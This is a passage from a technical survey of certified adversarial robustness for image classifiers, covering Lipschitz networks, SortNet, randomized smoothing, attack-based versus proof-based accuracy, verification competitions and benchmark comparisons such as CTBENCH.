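For a 2-by-2 matrix this is a rotation, and training θ only changes the angle. The drawback is that training must evaluate and differentiate the formula in every layer at every step. A third group starts from orthogonal matrices and changes the optimiser, so that each update multiplies W by a small rotation.

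Training must also widen the margins, or the certificates will be correct but close to zero. One common loss for L = 1 is

max(0, √2 · ε − margin)

where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss reaches zero once the network certifies the input at radius ε. This is close in spirit to IBP training. The margin minus √2 · ε is a lower bound on the score gap over the whole ball, but it comes from one constant instead of a propagated box.

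Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the third approach in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They proved that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions by shifting some channels by one position and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. The table gives its ℓ2 results.

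| Dataset | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with generated images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

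The best earlier Lipschitz network in the LipNeXt comparison had 51 million parameters and certified 14.2% of ImageNet images at radius 1. Some of LipNeXt's gain comes from its size. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%.

These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found inputs that break the certificates of a formally verified certifier when the network runs in ordinary floating point. An adversary who controls the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Most verifiers make the same assumption, so the problem extends beyond Lipschitz methods. LipNeXt calls for some care because it trains in low precision, and the validity of its constant then depends on the arithmetic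 of the whole pipeline, as Brau and colleagues note.

### ℓ∞-distance networks and SortNet

The usual method of limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 fails for ℓ∞ perturbations. An affine layer has an ℓ∞ constant of at most 1 only if the absolute weights of each neuron add up to at most 1. A neuron that weights d inputs equally can therefore at most average them, so flipping one input from 0 to 1 changes the average by only 1/d. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that adding depth doesn't solve this problem. For simple logical functions such as AND and OR, there are datasets of zeros and ones on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for 784 inputs, whatever its size and activation function. A nearest-neighbour classifier certifies a radius of 1/2 on the same data.

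Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, had already avoided the problem by dropping the weighted sum. Their neuron computes the largest difference between its inputs and its weights:

u = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If no input moves by more than ε, neither does u. For inputs (0.2, 0.9) and weights (0.5, 0.5), the differences are 0.3 and 0.4, and u is the larger difference plus b, or 0.4 + b. Moving each input by up to 0.1 keeps u between 0.3 + b and 0.5 + b. A box of radius ε therefore never grows as it passes through the layers. At ε = 8/255, a margin above 2ε, or about 0.063, proves robustness.

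These networks are hard to train because only the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so only one weight per neuron receives a gradient. Direct training updated fewer than 1% of their parameters in an epoch. The solution was to start with a smoother distance, the ℓp norm with p = 8, in which every difference affects the output, and to raise p until only the largest one does.

SortNet, which Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced, also uses the smaller differences. It sorts them from largest to smallest and adds them up with the weights

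(1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ², …

These weights never add up to more than 1, so the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant stays at 1, and ρ = 0 gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron. With ρ = 0.5, the differences 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.0125 ≈ 0.59. To avoid sorting during training, SortNet randomly sets each difference to zero with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest, which on average equals the weighted sum.

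SortNet targets the same ℓ∞ balls as interval methods, so the table compares its clean and certified accuracy with AD-CERT's.

| Setting (ℓ∞) | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% / 98.14% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% / 93.40% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

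In 2022, SortNet beat every interval method in its comparison. Set-based training has since overtaken it everywhere except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet still leads by 4.5 points. SortNet's weaker results on the other colour images may come from its fully connected layers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues leave a convolutional version to future work. The SortNet figures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet come from a hybrid that puts a small ordinary network on top of SortNet and uses IBP to certify that part. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 took eight seconds for SortNet, compared with about ten hours for AD-CERT.

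At 8/255, SortNet classified 41.50% of images correctly under a 100-step PGD attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between 40.39% and 41.50%. De Palma's PGD-trained network reached a similar 41.62% under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any image. Adversarial training still gives higher clean accuracy, and larger networks trained with TRADES classify more than half of the images correctly under attack.

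### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how it is used. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict after random normal noise with standard deviation σ has changed every feature:

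g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + noise) = c )

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, p_B that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The prediction of g cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Suppose σ is 0.5 and f predicts "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, R is 0.64. If f predicted "cat" for 99% of the copies and "dog" for 1%, R would be 1.16.

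The proof asks which base classifier with these probabilities would be easiest to fool. With two classes, the answer is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the perturbation δ. Shifting the input by δ lowers the probability of the top class from p_A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R for two classes. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. The result is also a Lipschitz bound, since Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed class probability has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound depends only on the noise level σ, so the network can have any architecture.

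Since p_A can't be computed exactly for a neural network, one counts the network's votes on n noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound on p_A. The certificate can therefore be wrong, usually with a probability of at most 0.1% per input. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5 and that error rate, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.91. At σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous votes can't certify a radius of 1. This explains why, in the MNIST results of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), SmoothMix certifies 96.9% of images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.

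Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) report in *RRISE* that sampling in the original method took up to 100,000 evaluations and about 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, then subtract a safety allowance calibrated on held-out images. One forward pass then replaces up to 10,000 evaluations, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing. Including preparation, the method saves computation overall after roughly 100,000 inputs. Its guarantee is weaker because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images, which may not be true of inputs that an attacker has already altered.

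The base classifier must also handle heavy noise. One can train it on noisy images or, as *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes, remove the noise with a pretrained diffusion model before an off-the-shelf network classifies the image.

On ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 1, smoothing certified 37% of images in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 57%. LipNeXt certified 22.4% in 2026 at the same norm and radius. However, smoothing requires thousands of evaluations per image and has a small chance of error. Hu and colleagues also note that most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images.

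The highest recent certified accuracies for CIFAR-10 use a third norm, ℓ1, which adds up the absolute changes to all features. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 85.0% at ℓ1 radius 1 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 59.4% and 29.2% for an earlier method. Its method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. A certificate for the approximation holds for the network only if it accounts for the approximation error, so these figures are hard to compare with results from sampling.

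### Why the norms cannot be mixed

An ℓ2 radius of 1 does not necessarily allow larger changes than an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, because the two radii measure different things. As Cohen and colleagues illustrate, an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel, or of 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels in every pixel at once.

For inputs with n features, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ2 ball only if the ℓ2 radius is at least

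ε · √n

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. This is about four times the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the smallest radius in those results.

The conversion allows a rough comparison with AD-CERT. Dividing 108/255 by √3,072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.95/255, so the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt is provably robust at almost 2/255 on at least 55.8% of images. AD-CERT certifies 65.08% at 2/255 with a much smaller network and no generated images. However, LipNeXt was trained for a different perturbation set, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

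The conversion gives a smaller ℓ∞ radius for larger images. At the common ImageNet resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ ball of only 0.66/255. Zhang, Cai and colleagues report from earlier theoretical work that smoothing cannot give useful ℓ∞ guarantees beyond a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so better base classifiers would not remove this limit.

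## How robustness is measured and compared

Robustness figures for two networks can mean different things even when both are tested on the same perturbation set, because some figures are based on attacks and others on proofs. A successful attack shows that a network is not robust on an image, and a verifier's proof shows that it is. For some images, no attack succeeds and the verifier finds no proof. Attack-based figures count these images as robust, while proof-based figures count them as not robust.

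### One test, three percentages

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 images, a network classifies 800 correctly before any perturbation. AutoAttack finds an error for 240 of those 800 and fails on the other 560. A verifier then proves robustness for 400 of the 560 and runs out of time on the other 160.

| Outcome | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any perturbation | 200 | no |
| Correct, but AutoAttack finds an error | 240 | no |
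| Survives AutoAttack, no proof | 160 | unknown |
| Survives AutoAttack, proof found | 400 | yes |

Clean accuracy is 80%, attack accuracy is 56% and certified accuracy is 40%. The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly everywhere in the perturbation set. It is at least 40%, because 400 of the 1,000 images are proven robust, and at most 56%, because 440 others have a known error. The test does not show where in this range the true value lies. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and a stronger verifier could raise the lower one.

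The four quantities always come in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Clean accuracy therefore sets a ceiling for the other three, but a network can have a high clean accuracy and no robustness at all.

These limits apply to the 1,000 test images. For new images from the same source, sampling adds an uncertainty of about ±3 percentage points to a certified accuracy of 40%. With 10,000 images, the usual size of a full test set, it is about ±1 point.

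### What an attack can show

PGD accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after a PGD attack. It depends on the number of steps, the step size, the number of starting points and the loss that the attack tries to raise. For example, the PGD accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell by about four percentage points when they increased the number of steps from 7 to 20.

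More PGD steps do not help if the computed gradient is zero. Suppose a network with two classes scores the correct class 2 higher than the other. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to this gap is about −0.12. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction, but it widens the gap to 200 and shrinks the derivative's magnitude to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. PGD moves each feature by the sign of its gradient, and the sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves its starting point. PGD accuracy rises although the network is no more robust than before.

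Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes less likely. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD, a version of PGD with 100 steps, raises the cross-entropy. It halves its step size when progress stalls and continues from the best point so far.
2. APGD runs again with a different loss, aiming at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, treating the network as linear around the current point. It succeeds if the change fits inside the perturbation set.
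4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image, up to 5,000 times, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to an error.

The loss in the second attack is

(target score − correct score) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest scores. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by 100, so the loss stays the same and its gradient does not vanish. Square Attack covers networks whose gradients are misleading for other reasons.

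AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models and measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten points. AutoAttack accuracy is still an upper limit on a network's true robust accuracy, because the suite does not adapt to the network under test. Mao and colleagues note in CTBENCH that attacks adapted to a particular defence have often broken it.

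Papers use different names for these measures. Mao and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy", while Koller and colleagues use "falsified accuracy", which they define as the share of images for which PGD finds an adversarial example. Their figures must instead be the share for which PGD finds none, because their falsified and verified accuracies on MNIST add up to far more than 100%. That would be impossible under their definition, since an image with an adversarial example can't also be proved robust.

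### What a verifier can show

Researchers usually compute certified accuracy with branch and bound, under a time limit per image. CTBENCH first tries IBP, then CROWN-IBP, and passes only the remaining images to MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds each. An image without a proof of robustness counts as a failure, so certified accuracy depends on the verifier, the time limit and the speed of the computer.

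The choice between strong verifiers makes little difference. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound tool, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At ε = 2/255, both tools certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. At ε = 8/255, they disagreed on nine. But both tools use the same principles, so their agreement doesn't mean that the uncertified images lack robustness.

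The verification time limit affects total computing time more than the ranking of methods. In their 2026 study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracies fell somewhat, but mostly the same configurations performed best. Total verification time at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR.

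Some certified accuracies are based on very few images. CTBENCH lists the certified accuracy of PGD-trained networks as approximately zero because MN-BaB failed on each of the first ten images. A verifier that could prove 26% of all images robust would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 5% of the time. De Palma's test, which certified 1.2% of 500 images at 2/255, is much stronger evidence that certified accuracy is low.

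Koller and colleagues use a stricter measure, fast-verified accuracy, which allows the verifier only one zonotope pass per image. The time for a pass grows polynomially with the size of the network. By contrast, they note that verifying SABR's MNIST networks with branch and bound took up to 34 hours. Fast-verified accuracy suits systems that must check many inputs quickly, but it is a poor measure of robustness because an overly loose zonotope alone can make an image fail the test. It also favours networks whose training kept their zonotopes small.

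### Weak attacks and weak verifiers

A weak attack can make any network look more robust than it is, but the risk is greatest for adversarially trained networks. Accuracy under attack is usually the only informative measure of their robustness, because their certified accuracy is close to zero. For a network with set-based training, formal verification guarantees a minimum accuracy that does not depend on the attack used.

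The networks also differ in how accurately attacks can measure their robustness. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of neurons that switch on or off as the input varies within the perturbation set. Each switch can put a kink in the loss, which makes gradients less reliable. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many switching neurons as those trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. Attacks on IBP-trained networks are therefore more likely to come close to the worst case, even with few steps.

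A weak verifier underestimates the robustness of networks that were not trained for tight intervals. The underestimate is largest for adversarially trained networks, but the choice of verifier can also reverse the ranking of set-based methods. The table gives Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last column is the share of images for which neither PGD nor a branch-and-bound search found an error.

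| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% | 62.62% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 30.92% | 64.21% | 66.09% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

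The IBP-trained network ranks first and the MTL-IBP network last when IBP is the verifier, but MTL-IBP ranks first and the IBP-trained network last when MN-BaB verifies the same networks. The true robust accuracy of the IBP-trained network lies within a range of 0.11 points. The range for MTL-IBP is 3.28 points, but even its lower end is far above the upper end for IBP, so MTL-IBP is certainly more robust on these images.

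The number of switching neurons helps explain the difference. In the MTL-IBP network, sampling found that 1.53% of neurons switched, while IBP bounds could not rule out switching for 3.42%. In the IBP-trained network, the figures were 0.97% and 1.26%. Branch and bound can resolve the additional uncertain neurons by splitting the problem, which a single pass of interval bounds cannot do.

### Radius and output size

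Certified accuracy records only whether each image can be verified at one radius. The largest verified radius is the largest one at which the verifier can prove that an image's classification is robust. A verifier can find it by bisection, trying a larger radius after each proof and a smaller one after each failure. Eight tries narrow the search to 1/256 of the initial range. The smallest radius at which an attack succeeds is an upper limit on the true robust radius, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

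Averaging verified radii over a test set can hide large differences between networks. Suppose one network has a verified radius of 1/255 on every image, and another has 4/255 on a quarter of the images and zero on the rest. Both average 1/255. At ε = 1/255, their certified accuracies are 100% and 25%, but at 2/255 they are 0% and 25%. A curve of certified accuracy against radius would show this difference but require many more verification runs.

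Output-set size measures how large the enclosure of the outputs is. Koller and colleagues computed it for the first 1,000 MNIST test images, using a norm based on the box around each enclosure. The average was 1.85 for zonotope training, 4.77 for IBP, 5.26 for SABR and 276 for TRADES. A small enclosure makes robustness easier to prove, but its size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. Dividing every score by 100 would shrink both the enclosure and the gaps between scores by a factor of 100, without changing any predictions. The measure also favours zonotope training, whose loss penalises a closely related size.

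Lipschitz constants have the same problem with scale. For the same four networks, Koller and colleagues report constants of about 10⁸ for TRADES, 3 × 10¹² for zonotope training and above 10¹⁶ for the two interval methods. TRADES therefore ranks first by Lipschitz constant, although it ranks last by output size. Constants this large are useless for certificates because a certified radius is the margin divided by a multiple of the constant.

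### The standard datasets and networks

Most studies of set-based training report results for the same three image datasets and five radii. The last column of the table gives the clean accuracy that Mao and colleagues obtained with ordinary training.

| Dataset | Training / test images | Image size | Classes | Usual ℓ∞ radii | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 / 10,000 | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 99.50% |
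| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 91.27% |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64, colour | 200 | 1/255 | 47.96% |

The usual network is CNN-7, which has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, with batch normalisation and a ReLU after every layer except the last. With more than ten million parameters, it is large for a verifier to handle but small for image classification. Even after ordinary training, it misclassifies more than half of the images in TinyImageNet. A certified accuracy of 28% on that dataset is therefore best compared with this network's ceiling of about 48%.

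Research on adversarial training has its own benchmark, RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020. It ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. For ℓ∞ perturbations, its rankings use a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Networks that behave randomly or have mostly zero gradients do not qualify, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them. Entries may use any architecture and are often much larger than CNN-7, so comparing one with a certified CNN-7 mixes the effects of the training method and the network. RobustBench also has no ranking for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where set-based methods have improved most.

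### The verification competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has ranked verifiers, the tools that produce certified accuracies, every year since 2020. Entrants cannot change the networks their tools are tested on, so the competition doesn't rank training methods.

Each task consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. According to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The organisers checked each counterexample by running the network on it. They had no such check for proofs, so a false proof would go unnoticed unless another tool found a counterexample.

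The time limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for 100 images at 216 seconds each. Certified training studies allow far more time. At 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images, the full set could take up to 116 days on one machine.

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, the toolbox that contains zonotope training. PyRAT also uses zonotopes but combines them with branch and bound. It took part in every benchmark, while CORA entered only nine. The final score adds up the results of all benchmarks, so a tool's rank depends on how many it enters as well as how well it performs on them. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, as its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify*.

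The seventh and latest edition took place in Lisbon in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers again ran all tools themselves on rented cloud computers, using standard file formats and the settings that each tool's developers had chosen.

### CTBENCH: the same conditions for every method

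Papers on new training methods often copied the results of older methods from earlier publications, even when those results came from shorter training, a weaker verifier or less tuning. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They used the same code to train CNN-7 with every method. For each dataset and radius, every method also ran for the same number of epochs: 70 on MNIST, 160 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 160 on TinyImageNet. In every run, ε grew from zero to its target and stayed there for a final phase. They then searched for the best settings for each method separately, including the weight on the robust loss and a penalty on large network weights that reduces overfitting.

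They also corrected two errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some programs split a batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part separately. Others used different statistics for the attack and for the loss, so the attack targeted a slightly different network from the one being trained.

The table shows certified accuracy in CTBENCH. The last two rows show how far the best newer method (SABR, TAPS, STAPS or MTL-IBP) leads IBP, first in the original publications and then in CTBENCH.

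| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.26% | 93.80% | 55.99% | 35.28% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21% | 93.90% | 57.11% | 32.59% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 98.40% | 93.68% | 63.61% | 35.34% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 93.95% | 61.27% | 35.25% | 21.58% |
| STAPS | 98.47% | 93.64% | 64.21% | 35.11% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37% | 93.90% | 64.41% | 35.41% | 27.73% |
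| Lead over IBP, published | 0.44 | 0.52 | 10.39 | 0.47 | 8.22 |
| Lead over IBP, CTBENCH | 0.26 | 0.15 | 8.42 | 0.13 | 7.91 |

The lead shrinks in every column, and at the two large radii it almost disappears, becoming smaller than the variation between training runs. When Mao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255 with three random seeds, IBP averaged 34.99% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. STAPS, which was second to last in the single run, had the highest average, at 35.32%. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the best newer methods lead by many times this variation.

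Mao and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of tuning from that of the corrected code, but in one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in CTBENCH, and new settings gave 93.80%.

The methods also tend to succeed and fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4,311 images were certified for all six networks and 2,350 for none of them. If the networks' failures were independent, the expected numbers would be 507 and 35. Some images are apparently hard for every method, so changing the test images would raise or lower all the scores together. Comparisons on a shared test set are therefore more precise than the sampling error of each score suggests.

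### Comparing whole trade-offs

CTBENCH chose settings for their certified accuracy and treated clean accuracy as secondary. Someone who cares about both could prefer a different network trained with the same method. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

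To find the fronts, an optimiser varied all the settings together, including the learning rate, training radius, attack strength and weight on the interval loss. It fitted a statistical model to the results so far and chose the next settings by how much they were likely to extend the front. Each method got 300 training runs per dataset and radius. Branch and bound on every run would have taken too long, so the search used faster verifiers, and α,β-CROWN checked only the best candidates, with 1,000 seconds per image.

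The table gives clean and certified accuracy for CTBENCH's network, before the arrow, and for a comparable network from the new front, after it.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 → 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 → 50.98 / 35.35 | 26.77 / 19.82 → 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 → 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 → 52.47 / 34.41 | 28.44 / 22.14 → 30.82 / 22.20 |
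| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 → 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 → 56.06 / 34.26 | 30.58 / 20.96 → 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 → 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 → 54.18 / 35.27 | 35.97 / 27.73 → 39.75 / 30.67 |

Even CTBENCH had reported results well below what the methods could achieve. CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy at 2/255 was almost nine points higher than in CTBENCH, and its certified accuracy was nearly four points higher. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in the two older methods to the weight κ on the clean loss, which Gowal and colleagues had lowered gradually during training but later studies had dropped.

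At the small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined front of all methods. SABR is stronger at the end of the front with high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP is stronger at the end with high certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, SABR's clean accuracy is 2.35 points higher and MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 3.25 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, another SABR network reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is about two points higher than MTL-IBP's, and its certified accuracy is less than half a point lower.

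At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front. Kaulen and colleagues describe IBP and CROWN-IBP as the best choices for high clean accuracy. In the table, however, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and IBP the highest certified accuracy, and the four certified accuracies are within 1.1 points of each other. The ranking of the methods at this radius is therefore unsettled, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled.

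The new fronts also change how knowledge distillation compares with MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 28.19%, beating CTBENCH's version of MTL-IBP. The retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% at nearly the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT still leads by about half a point. Nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as much, so they may improve too.

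The search that produced the fronts used fast verifiers, whose results predict final certified accuracy poorly for some methods. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the rank correlation between the fast verifier's certified accuracy and the final one was only 0.33 across ten networks, so the search may have missed better settings. It also trained each configuration only once, so a configuration can reach the front by chance. In repeated runs the standard deviation reached half a point, and Kaulen and colleagues count only larger differences as significant. By that standard, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is significantly higher than SABR's on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

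Like most of the field, Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the same test images they used for the final scores. To see how much this inflates the results, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The fronts were worse for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the drop comes from the smaller training set, unless the final networks were retrained on all the images. The rest is upward bias from tuning on the test set, which affects nearly every published certified accuracy.

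## Zonotope training against TRADES on image classification

Koller and colleagues compared zonotope training with TRADES, the adversarial method that their loss extends, and with two interval methods, IBP and SABR. TRADES had the highest accuracy on clean images and under attack on all four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, however, a single zonotope pass could not prove the TRADES network robust for any image. Zonotope training usually came between TRADES and the interval methods in clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Its average fast-verified accuracy was the highest only on MNIST.

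### The experiments

Every method trained the same network, which has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10 it has at most about 2.5 million weights, compared with more than ten million in CNN-7. Koller and colleagues added SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers, to the three standard datasets. The table gives their settings for zonotope training, and its last column is the factor that multiplies the F-radius in the loss.

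| Dataset | Radius ε | Weight τ | Epochs | τ/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 70 | 1 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 0.01 | 70 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.005 | 160 | 0.64 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 0.1 | 70 | 25.5 |

Koller and colleagues reimplemented TRADES, IBP and SABR instead of copying published results, so that all four methods would share a network and a training schedule. They kept the settings of the original papers where they could. TRADES used 1/λ = 6, and IBP weighted the clean and interval losses equally. SABR's small box had a tenth of the full radius on CIFAR-10 and four tenths on MNIST and SVHN. They left out the penalties that Shi and colleagues add to interval training during the warm-up.

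They trained each network five times and averaged the best three runs. Their reason was that most papers report only the best result, often without giving the number of runs. Averaging three runs is better than reporting a single best run, but dropping the two worst still overstates performance. If results are normally distributed, the average of the best three out of five lies about 0.55 standard deviations above the true mean. The overstatement is largest for methods whose results vary most between runs, and the average can hide up to two failed runs.

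### Accuracy, attacks and proofs on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 show the pattern clearly. The PGD column gives accuracy under attack, which the paper calls "falsified accuracy".

| Method | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | Fast-verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.96% | 67.35% | 0% |
| Zonotope training | 63.87% | 55.17% | 37.79% |
| SABR | 54.20% | 48.04% | 39.96% |

Zonotope training had 19 points lower clean accuracy than TRADES and 12 points lower accuracy under attack, but a quick verifier could prove robustness for more than a third of the images. Its clean accuracy was almost 10 points higher than SABR's and its accuracy under attack was 7 points higher, while its fast-verified accuracy was about 2 points lower.

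Much of TRADES's lead under attack comes from its higher clean accuracy. The attack caused the TRADES network to misclassify 19% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 14% for zonotope training and 11% for SABR. However, the zonotope-trained network had classified far fewer images correctly before the attack.

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns, which is 0% to 67.35% for TRADES, 37.79% to 55.17% for zonotope training and 39.96% to 48.04% for SABR. All three ranges overlap, so the table does not show which network is the most robust. The zero for TRADES means that the verifier proved nothing, and the network may well be robust on most of the images that survived PGD. A stronger verifier might not help much, since De Palma's could prove almost nothing for a PGD-trained network at the same radius.

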